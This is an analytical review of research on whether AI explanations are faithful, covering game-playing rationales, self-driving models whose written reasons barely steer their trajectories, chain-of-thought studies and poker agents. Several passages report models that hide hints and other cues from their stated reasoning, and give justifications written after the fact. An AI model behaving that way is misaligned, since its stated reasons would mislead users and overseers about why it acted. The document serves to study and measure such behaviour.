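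Legal scholars have made a similar argument about explainable AI in general. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Nicholson Price (2025) endorses Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen's argument that post hoc explanations are "insincere". A prisoner who is refused parole and given a merely plausible reason does not know what to change before the next hearing. This objection is stronger than a general worry about trust because it identifies something people want to do with an explanation but cannot do with a rationale.

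It also conflicts with one of Riedl's own arguments. Riedl thinks that when a machine fails, non-experts mainly want a remedy and need enough information to choose one. They may need to know, for example, whether the fault was in a sensor or in what the system had learned. But the players who supplied the Frogger explanations had no sensors that could fail, so a generator trained only on their words has no examples of such a fault. It would probably explain a move caused by one with a reason about traffic.

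*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) takes a more favourable view of the Frogger work. It grants that the rationales are not guaranteed to be correct, but values them because they suit the people who read them. It suggests that some form of fact-checking might deal with the errors. That could work for a rationale that mentions a truck where there is none, but checking whether a stated reason is why the agent acted would require an intervention test or access to the agent's computation.

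Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes that passing an evaluation is not evidence of explanation if a program that merely attaches good reasons to known decisions could also pass. Wang is concerned with language models that explain human decisions, so the test fits the Frogger study well, because humans made the rated moves. The study's generator merely attached good reasons to those moves, and it did well on every scale. By this standard, Ehsan and colleagues showed that a network can learn to produce plausible rationales, which was their main claim. They left open whether the rationales give any insight into why the agent acts.

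The group replies that rationales were never meant to be sufficient on their own. Both Frogger papers accept that other techniques may have to supplement them when someone needs a deeper explanation. Riedl likewise says they are probably "only one part of the solution" and asks how incorrect rationales affect trust. Ehsan and Riedl also question whether explanations should always encourage people to accept what a system does. They suggest that it might be better to encourage reasonable scepticism in radiologists whose software decides which cases they see first.

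This is a good reply if users know when they need the deeper explanation. The preference study gives some reason to doubt that they would, because most participants wanted the more elaborate rationales after a failure, when the real cause matters most. In 2017, the group proposed adding more and more errors to rationales to see when people's confidence would fall. The 2019 studies did not include that experiment, although other researchers have since tested how people respond to wrong explanations.

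## Self-driving cars that state reasons for their manoeuvres

The Frogger generator received the agent's move and the board, but no information about how the agent had chosen the move. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to connect explanations more closely to decisions. They built one network to drive and another to explain, and trained the second to use the same parts of the camera image as the first. They called the second network's output introspective explanations and compared it with "rationalizations" from a generator that could use any part of the image.

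Newer driving models write a reason before they plan the car's path. In most designs the planning step can use that reason, so the text can influence the driving, unlike the explanations in Kim and colleagues' work. Several experiments from 2026 tested how much influence it has.

### Two networks that attend to the same places

The driving network, or *controller*, takes the last four frames from a dashboard camera, along with data such as the car's speed, and predicts its acceleration and change of course. It first converts the frames into a grid of 240 regions. It then gives each region i an *attention weight* αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and combines the numbers xᵢ that describe the regions into a weighted sum:

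y = Σ αᵢxᵢ

A region with a weight near zero can hardly affect the driving, but a large weight doesn't guarantee an effect, because later layers may not use the region. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to filter out regions that attract attention but have no effect.

The explanation generator receives the controller's two outputs as well as information from the image. It writes a description, such as "the car slows down", and then a reason. Kim and colleagues compared three versions:

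- **Strong alignment.** The generator has no attention weights of its own and works from the controller's weighted sums.
- **Weak alignment.** The generator has its own weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's. For each frame, the penalty is proportional to Σ αᵢᶜ(log αᵢᶜ − log αᵢʲ), where αᶜ are the controller's weights and αʲ the generator's. It is zero when the two sets are identical.
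- **Rationalisation.** The generator has its own weights and pays no penalty.

In one clip, the controller gave weight to a vehicle ahead. The aligned versions produced explanations like "because the car in front is moving slowly". The unconstrained generator gave that vehicle little weight and wrote "because it's turning to the right".

The table shows how closely the explanations matched the wording of human ones, measured by the standard CIDEr-D score, and how often people judged the texts correct. Three judges rated each of 250 video segments, and a text counted as correct if at least two accepted it.

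| Version | Similarity to human explanations | Explanations correct | Descriptions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

Alignment improved the automatic score but made little difference to the judges' assessments. Weak alignment beat rationalisation by five explanations out of 250, and strong alignment did slightly worse than no alignment. Kim and colleagues suggest that a controller may attend to places where a stop sign could be, which might mislead a generator that has to use exactly the same evidence.

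Even perfect alignment would only guarantee that the two networks used the same region. Within it, the controller might respond to the width of the gap ahead while the generator described the speed of the car beyond it. The researchers also froze the controller after training it, so no explanation could change how it drove. These explanations could be correlationally faithful at best, in the terms Roy and colleagues used for their duck-hunting agent.

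### BDD-X: reasons supplied by onlookers

To train the generator, Kim and colleagues built a dataset called BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation). It contains 6,984 video clips of human drivers, with over 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 labelled actions. Annotators hired online watched the clips, imagined that they were driving instructors, and typed what the driver was doing in one box and why in another.

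The annotators tended to agree about the reasons. In 165 stretches of video, two of them had described the action in identical words, and their reasons for it had a similarity score of 201, compared with 137 for a reason taken from a different video of the same action. The annotators were therefore responding to the particular scene, not just giving a stock reason for braking. But nobody asked the drivers, so the annotators could have agreed on the wrong reasons, just as Nisbett and Wilson's readers agreed closely but wrongly about what had influenced them.

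Kim and colleagues describe the annotators' explanations as rationalisations and note that no person can supply the true reasons of a neural network. An explanation can therefore match an annotator's and score well without being true of the controller. Suppose a driver stops and the annotator mentions a pedestrian, but the controller predicts a stop because the car ahead is braking. An explanation that cites the pedestrian would score better than one that cites the car ahead, even though only the second is true of the controller. The better scores for alignment show that the explanations became more like an onlooker's, so the researchers claim an improvement in plausibility. The scores don't measure faithfulness or how passengers react to a wrong explanation.

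### Models that write the reason first

A *vision-language-action model* takes in images and text and produces actions. In a car, the action is usually a *trajectory*, a list of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. Many of these models write a chain of thought before the trajectory.

NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a single sentence that its developers call a chain of causation, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". Like Kim and colleagues' generator, it learned from reasons assigned by others, in this case human annotators and an automatic labelling program. The team also tested the model on a real vehicle.

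Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe how the sentence reaches the planner. A language model called Cosmos-Reason processes the input and writes the sentence. A second network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory by *diffusion*, which means that it starts from random numbers and refines them in steps. The language model's processing of the images, the car's recent motion and the sentence guides this refinement. In symbols, the two stages are:

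c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x)

Here x is everything the model receives, c is the reasoning and a is the trajectory. The second stage also receives x, so nothing in this design prevents the action expert from using the images to produce the trajectory and ignoring the reasoning.

Other models connect text and trajectory differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning, then generates codes for small movements as if they were further words. ORION's language model sends its planner a list of numbers instead of words. OmniDrive's planner doesn't use the reasoning, so the text cannot affect the path. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 such methods, that text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

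The carmaker XPeng's model in *XCoT-VLA* (2026) writes two to six codes from a fixed list instead of prose, such as one for slowing down and one for holding at a red light. To make the training labels, a program first works out the manoeuvre from the recorded trajectory. Several vision-language models then suggest reasons for it, and the program picks the one they agree on most. The labels are therefore written after the fact, although the trained driving model writes its codes before acting. The codes reduced the average error along the road by about a fifth on general driving. But the trajectory generator also receives the images, so this improvement doesn't establish that a particular code produced a particular manoeuvre.

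### Changing the reason while the scene stays the same

Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, ran an intervention test on AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and a later version called Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a new trajectory from the edited version. The images and all other inputs stayed the same. They made five kinds of edit:

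| Edit | Original reasoning | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green" | Nothing |
| Filler | "Keep lane to continue driving…" | Dots of the same length |
| Reverse | "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" | "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side" |
| Negate | "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" | A fixed text to the effect that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed |
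| Swap | "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" | A decision from another scene, such as accelerating to keep up with the car ahead |

Intervention tests on text answers usually check whether the answer changes. A trajectory is harder to score because almost any edit will shift it slightly. For each scene s and edit T, the researchers therefore measured the average distance D between matching points on the new trajectory and the original one:

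d_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s))

Some of that distance may come from the change of wording alone. To remove this part, they had a language model paraphrase the original reasoning, measured how far the paraphrase moved the trajectory, and subtracted the result:

Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

Suppose that reversing the reason moves a trajectory by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the trajectory by 0.3 metres. The difference, 0.6 metres, is the effect of the changed meaning. A negative difference means that the paraphrase moved the trajectory more than the reversal did.

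To judge whether 0.6 metres is a lot, the researchers also blanked the model's camera images and measured how far the trajectory moved. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset, and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

### What each model did with the edited text

The table gives the average effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is in the last column.

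| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Reverse | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

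Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, an instruction to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase. Manalu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly need some text to be present. Alternatively, removing the text may disrupt them because they were never trained without it.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to AutoVLA and ORION. The meaning-changing edits replaced Alpamayo's entire sentence, but only the justification for the action in AutoVLA's longer reasoning and the justification that follows ORION's recommended action. The rest of those two models' text may still have pointed to the original decision.

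Alpamayo-R1 responded to reversed reasons but barely to negated or swapped ones, which suggests that it does not follow the meaning of its text. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between the two versions is that Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so this training may have made the text more influential.

Yet deleting Alpamayo-1.5's sentence hardly changed the model's trajectory. A wrong sentence could still matter on the road, because reversing the sentence's meaning shifted the trajectory's last point 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is roughly the width of a car.

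Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak because changing the meaning of the text never had more than about a fifth of the effect of removing the camera input. This is a demanding test, since a nudge round a truck may take less than a metre, and a model that followed the edited sentence perfectly could still score low. Distance also doesn't show direction, so a trajectory that moved by a metre after "left" became "right" may have moved to the right or just become shorter.

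### Saying left and going right

In a separate check that needed no edits, the researchers took scenes where a model's reasoning committed it to the left or the right and looked at which side its trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Stated side matched the path | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not given |
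| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models' text predicted the side about as well as a coin toss would have. ORION specified a side too rarely to support a conclusion.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the problem. A car that nudges left round a truck and then returns to its line ends with no sideways shift, and on a road that bends right it ends up to the right. Alpamayo's sentences often describe such nudges. AutoVLA's endpoints lie so far apart that its statements probably include many full turns, which are easier to score. A fairer test would measure the car's position relative to its lane as it passes the truck.

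If the figures are even roughly right, a model whose path depends more on the meaning of its text does not necessarily describe its direction more accurately. Alpamayo-1.5's path depended most on what its text meant, yet its text was the least accurate about which way it would go. AutoVLA's text was usually right about the direction, although its path was far less sensitive to the text's meaning.

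### Removing the truck

Manalu and colleagues also tested the stated reasons by editing the scene. If a model said that it was going round a truck, they erased the truck from every camera image and ran the model again, this time leaving it free to write new reasoning. They chose the image-editing program that five people had rated best of three. It could also erase shadows and reflections, and the researchers discarded any scene where a trace of the object remained, such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights. They prepared edited scenes for 104 objects named by AutoVLA, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 157 by Alpamayo-1.5. They left out ORION because its dataset rarely offered a single removable object.

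None of the new reasoning described the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that the objects in the text come from the images. The trajectories were less reliable. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on its left. With the object gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same.

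This experiment tests the stated cause directly, because if the truck made the car move over, the car should stay in its line once the truck is gone. It could have been the most informative part of the study, but Manalu and colleagues report it only in words. They don't say how many trajectories changed, by how much, or how often the new path contradicted the new reason.

### Five reasons at one green light

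In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) judged Alpamayo-1.5 more harshly. They took a scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light and replaced the model's reasoning with each of five alternatives: that a pedestrian was approaching, that the light had turned red, or that the car should speed up, turn left or turn right. A model that used its reasoning should have produced five different paths.

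Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories stayed close together whatever reasons the researchers injected, even when they hid the images, the record of the car's recent motion, or both. The injected reasons did not affect a second driving model, OpenREAD, while it had images. They began to affect it when the researchers hid the images, and clearly affected it when the researchers hid the motion record too. Chembu and colleagues call the reasoning "ornamental".

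That conclusion is too broad for a test on a single scene, and it conflicts with the KAIST results, in which Alpamayo-1.5 was the model most sensitive to meaning. The two studies may be compatible if a clear view of a green light outweighs a sentence about a red one, but sentences have more effect in less obvious scenes. That doesn't explain why the text had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5 when the model had no other information. The injected text may never have reached the action expert in that set-up. The KAIST average over 349 scenes is the better guide to whether the text has any effect, though the text may still have none in many individual scenes.

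The rest of *CausalDriveBench* tests whether models can identify what matters in a scene. Its labels distinguish things that affect the car now, such as a green light, from things that soon could, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and things that are merely visible, such as a parked car. An object belongs to the first group if the car would have moved differently without it, which is also the criterion behind the truck experiment. Across 13 models, accuracy on 7,285 questions about what matters in a scene had almost no correlation with accuracy in planning a path. A model's good driving is therefore little reason to trust its explanations, or vice versa.

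### Rewarding reasons and paths that agree

Developers can also train a model to make its reasoning and trajectory match. According to Chembu and colleagues, Alpamayo's reinforcement learning already rewards this match, along with good reasoning and good trajectories. The KAIST direction check found no sign that this training had worked for left and right, since Alpamayo-1.5 did no better than the version without reinforcement learning.

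Chembu and colleagues suspect that the agreement reward also did harm, because rewarding reasons that fit ordinary driving discourages correct reasoning about unusual situations. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of their questions correctly, compared with 71% for the general-purpose model they treat as its parent and 46% expected from random answers. Poor formatting may account for part of the drop, since their scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong. Their explanation is a guess based on three models with different rewards, and they didn't retrain any of them to check it.

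In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained models with different rewards. They first compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They therefore thought a reward should cover every step of the reasoning as well as the final match.

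Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then gives a trajectory. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links:

1. Does the description fit the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the trajectory carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the trajectory fit the justification?

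During training, the planner tries to maximise

−ADE + Σ λ log c(u, v)

where ADE is the average distance between its trajectory and the human driver's, c(u, v) is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that step v is consistent with step u, and λ sets how much each link counts.

The researchers trained their planner on about 100,000 American driving scenes and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. The table compares it with versions trained with other rewards. "Fully consistent" means all five links passed.

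| Reward | Trajectory error | Fully consistent | Description fits image | Trajectory fits manoeuvre | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 28% | 48% | 60% | 43% |
| Trajectory accuracy | 4.17 m | 43% | 52% | 74% | 59% |
| Agreement with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 58% | 77% | 78% | 65% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61% | 69% | 83% | 71% |

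Pinocchio's reward made the outputs agree more often but slightly reduced accuracy. The reference-reasoning reward was better at matching the description to the image, but Pinocchio's advantage came from closer agreement between the text and the trajectory.

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced these scores and also supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from, so the scores would overstate the consistency of a planner that had picked up Gemini's mistakes. On a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

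Training of this kind grounds the text to some extent, because the first link rewards descriptions that fit the image, but it does not establish that the stated reason produced the trajectory. The planner can earn the reward by making its trajectory follow its justification, or by writing a justification for a trajectory it was going to produce anyway. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this, showing that a planner whose reasoning determines its actions must pass all five checks, but that one which bypasses its reasoning can pass them too. They write that telling the two apart would require overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" and seeing whether the car turned.

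Their final test changed the scene instead, using Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 images. The Pinocchio-trained planner responded properly in its reasoning in 18% of cases and in its trajectory in 32%. It did both together, and stated the hazard as the cause, in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three.

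The gap between 18% and 32% is more informative. In at least nine scenes, the planner's trajectory reacted properly to a hazard but its written reasoning did not. The reasoning therefore doesn't explain why the planner braked or swerved.

### Can a reason be true if the text had no effect?

A stated reason can be true even if the trajectory does not depend on the text, so none of these results proves that the stated reasons are false. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the image leads the model both to write "slowing for the pedestrian" and to brake. Editing the sentence would not change the braking, but the original sentence would still be true. People's explanations can work this way too. A driver may see a child, brake, and then say "there was a child", although the remark did not cause the braking. Kim and colleagues made their two networks attend to the same regions so that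 the explanation and the action would share a cause.

Manalu and colleagues hold that an explanation is reliable only if the car's trajectory depends on its meaning. But a stated reason can be true without meeting this standard, because the explanation and the trajectory may share a cause. Alpamayo-1.5's behaviour fits this possibility, since deleting the explanation did not affect its trajectory, and the model evidently had enough information to plan its path without it.

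But the sentence and the braking can also have different causes within the same input. The pedestrian might prompt the sentence while the car slows because of a red light, or because its recent motion shows that it was already slowing. Manalu and colleagues describe earlier experiments that make this a realistic worry. In those experiments, driving models planned well without images or reasoning, and got worse only when they lost the background information supplied as text. A model like that could describe the pedestrian from the image and plan its path from other information. Even when the sentence and the manoeuvre share a cause, the sentence is still wrong if it says "left" and the car goes right.

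How much this matters depends on who uses the text. A passenger who asks why the car braked needs only a true cause, whereas an engineer who wants to correct the car's driving by editing its explanation needs the trajectory to follow the text. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, the better experiment for the passenger's question is to remove the pedestrian, measure how much less the car slows, and compare that with the effect of removing something irrelevant of the same size, such as a parked bicycle.

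## Poker-playing language models: does the move follow from the stated reasoning?

Poker is a convenient game for checking whether a language-model agent's move follows from its stated reasoning, because a player can only fold, check, call or raise, and the usual reasons for choosing between these involve numbers. It is hard to make the same check on a driving model, which can move a car over by a few centimetres or by a metre.

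A poker-playing language model receives a text description of the cards and bets. It writes some reasoning and then a move in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries out the move. Other language-model agents work similarly, such as those using the ReAct design, which alternate between writing a thought and taking an action. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, point out that ReAct has no separate step for choosing among options. An agent can end a thought with "I should fold", which looks like a decision, and still write "raise" on the next line.

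### Hidden cues and corrupted reasoning

Two experiments from 2023 tested language models on multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than an agent's behaviour. In one of them, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted cues that pointed to a particular answer, such as the opinion of a supposed expert, and the cues swayed the models' answers. Chua and Evans, who built on this test, write in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that models such as GPT-3.5 justified their answers without mentioning the cues.

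Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered a model's chain of thought. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and settled on 4.67%. The question still said 24%, so the model had followed the altered reasoning.

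They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra problems. The model hardly needed the reasoning on the easiest science questions, where it scored 96% with or without it.

Researchers can plant a cue to find influences that the reasoning leaves out, or corrupt the reasoning to find text that the answer doesn't depend on. Neither method fully establishes whether the reasoning is faithful. As Lanham and colleagues note, post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and reasoning that the model does use can still be unfaithful.

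### Do newer models admit to following a cue?

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Chua and Evans compared three of them with similar models that lacked this training. They added a sentence such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" to a question and kept the cases where the model switched to B. They then used another model to judge whether the reasoning cited the added sentence as the reason for the switch.

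DeepSeek-R1's responses mentioned a cue's influence on the answer 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. The rate depended heavily on the cue. For DeepSeek-R1, it was only 25% when a black square marked the suggested answer. Almost no response from any model mentioned changing an answer because the user had asked "Are you sure?"

Chua and Evans suspect that the older models learned to hide such influences. Their developers had rewarded the whole response, and a tidy argument probably looks better than admitting to having deferred to a professor. When the researchers had GPT-4o score responses as a stand-in for that reward, it gave higher scores to the ones that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had no access to the developers' actual rewards.

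In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models. Among 10,276 answers that had switched to the option a cue suggested, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. The models most often acknowledged a cue presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79%), and least often a claim that they had given the same answer before (36%).

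These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's main analysis, but Young reports that Chen and colleagues found 39% in 2025 with the same categories of cue. Young's cues were more explicit, and the model may have changed since then.

The scoring method alone can also change the measured rate substantially. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second method accepted any response containing a phrase such as "the professor said" and sent only the rest to a panel of models, although a model can easily mention the professor without saying that it relied on the professor. Under the second method, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 95%, and the rate for the professor cue across all models rose from 54% to 97%.

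A user who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it than one who also sees the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither acknowledged it.

Some influences seem especially hard to detect from a model's stated reasoning. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) confirms that models trained by reinforcement learning mention cues more often, but finds that they rarely mention a cue in the order of the answers. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers have usually put the cue in the user's message and left the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, unchanged. The paper's tests show that how often models acknowledge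 a cue also varies with where and how it reaches them. This matters for agents because a developer's instructions can shape every move they make.

A hint may also influence the reasoning without being mentioned in it. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that the hint slightly biases many steps, and proposes regenerating the reasoning from different points to find the sentences that carry the effect.

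*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined the reasoning when a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The steps usually stayed very similar, and only the final attribution changed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. If nearly the same steps can lead to either answer, a reader can't tell from them why the model chose one over the other.

### Equity, pot odds and a reference action

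In ordinary questions it is often unclear whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given. In poker a little arithmetic can settle it. Each player in Texas Hold'em holds two private cards and combines them with up to five cards that everyone shares. A hand's *equity* is the share of the pot it would win on average if the players saw all the remaining cards without betting further. *Pot odds* compare the price of staying in the hand with the size of the pot. If the pot holds P chips and a call costs C chips, then

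pot odds = C / (P + C)

A player with equity e who pays C chips to call into a pot of P gets back e(P + C) chips on average. The call is profitable if e(P + C) > C, that is, if the equity is greater than the pot odds, C/(P + C). With 50 chips in the pot and 10 to pay, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167, so a hand that wins more than one time in six is worth a call.

Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used this comparison to assign a *reference action* to every decision at a simulated table. A program estimates the hand's equity from 500 random simulations. The reference action is to fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

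Wang then divided the question of whether a move follows from the agent's reasoning into two parts. The first is whether the stated conclusion follows from the agent's own numbers and rule. The second is whether the agent makes the move it has just announced.

### How a parser can invent a contradiction

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands. One player at each table had instructions to think step by step, write its decision on a labelled line, and then give the move in a format the program could read.

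Wang used two parsers (programs that extract information from text) to measure mismatches between decision and move. One searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the conclusion. The other read the labelled line.

| Model | Mismatch, from phrases | Responses parsed | Mismatch, from labelled line | Responses parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
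| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Suppose an agent writes, "I should raise. With a weaker hand it would be best to call," and then raises. The phrase parser picks out "best to call" and reports a contradiction, although the agent did what it had decided to do.

Most of the apparent unfaithfulness in the phrase-based figures therefore came from the parser. The Gemini comparison is probably cleaner than the Haiku one. Judging by the width of Wang's confidence intervals, both Gemini rates come from the same seat, while Haiku's 0.7% seems to come from a later, larger run in which the agent filled in a form. Wang doesn't extend the criticism to the experiments of Turpin and colleagues, who controlled the cue and didn't have to guess the conclusion from prose.

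An earlier poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reported a "knowing–doing gap". In one example, the small model Qwen2.5-3B reasons that a three and a ten make a weak hand and that folding is best, then raises. This is a real mismatch between conclusion and action, not a parsing error. But the study's measure of how common such cases are comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 20 pieces of reasoning per model for consistency. The averages ran from 1.53 to 1.88 out of 2, with Qwen2.5-3B lowest. The two studies are compatible if very small models contradict themselves more often than the ones Wang used.

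### A hand with 42% equity

To test the first step, Wang ran 150 more hands with Haiku in every seat. The agent had to write down its estimate of the equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. One logged hand looks like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Equity | 0.42 |
| Pot odds | 0.167 |
| Rule | Fold below the pot odds; raise if more than 0.05 above them; otherwise call |
| Decision | Call |

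The threshold for raising is 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. The agent's equity of 0.42 is almost twice that, so it should have raised under its own rule. Instead, it called and said that raising was "not justified" because of the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

The decision doesn't follow from the rule, but the added sentence gives a reason for departing from it, and the whole response would not mislead a reader about what the agent did. But equity should already reflect the number of opponents, so the agent seems to have counted the same weakness twice. The sentence also comes after the decision in the log, so it may be a post hoc justification.

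Of the 1,928 decisions Wang could fully parse, 62.1% matched the reference action. Wang sorted the errors with complete entries by cause, then did the same with DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Cause | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied its own rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

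In an example of the first cause from the study by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about 60% equity. The hand with 42% equity is an example of the second cause. Haiku misapplied its rule in 218 decisions (11.3% of all fully parsed decisions), compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

### Caution, or a rule that keeps asking for a raise?

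Haiku misapplied the rule 218 times, and in 99.5% of those cases it erred on the side of caution by calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that Haiku must be overriding the rule out of caution, because an agent that could not compare two numbers would make errors in both directions.

That argument holds only if the agent had enough chances to err in both directions, and it may not have. A player can check only when there is nothing to pay. The pot odds are then zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand above 5% equity, which few poker players would do. If the rule called for a raise in most situations, most misapplications had to be cautious, whatever caused them. Wang does not report how often the rule called for each move.

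The size of the errors supports Wang's interpretation better. The agent's stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, a gap so wide that an arithmetic mistake is unlikely.

Wang also tried to remove the caution by instructing the agent to apply the rule mechanically, without second thoughts about the quality of the hand. In a direct comparison over 150 hands, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Wang also ordered the agent to raise above the threshold "even with a weak-looking hand", which may account for some of the improvement. Even so, 96.4% of the remaining misapplications were cautious.

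Another of Wang's results is weaker than it looks. In the main experiment, giving one seat a rule about equity and pot odds did not reliably bring its moves closer to the reference. But that version of the rule allowed the agent to call or raise whenever its equity exceeded the pot odds, while often only a raise matched the reference, so an agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still score badly.

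Wang acknowledges that the reference action is a simplification. It ignores bluffing, the size of a raise and what opponents' bets reveal about their cards. The simulations also add noise. A typical estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, which is a large part of the 0.05 band for calling.

Wang replies that a misapplied rule is an internal contradiction, so it doesn't matter whether the reference is good poker. This is true of each case, since 0.42 is greater than 0.217 whatever the best move was. But the shares in the table do depend on the reference, because Wang looked for misapplications among decisions that differed from it and used the simulated equity to separate them from bad estimates. The study also has a single author and covers three models, none among the strongest available in 2026. Only two of the three took the more detailed test.

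### Agreement without a known cause

An agent that writes "call" and then calls has predicted its move accurately, but this doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the move. The model may have favoured a call as soon as it saw the cards, then written an equity estimate, a decision and a move that fitted that preference.

Caution may have lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's equity estimates. When an estimate was off by more than 0.15, it was too low four times out of five. A cautious agent can avoid a raise by breaking the rule, as Haiku did, or by reporting a lower equity and then following the rule correctly. Under Wang's method, the first would count as a misapplied rule and the second as a bad estimate. DeepSeek-Reasoner may simply be bad at estimating equity, but its low rate of misapplied rules doesn't rule out the same caution in its estimates.

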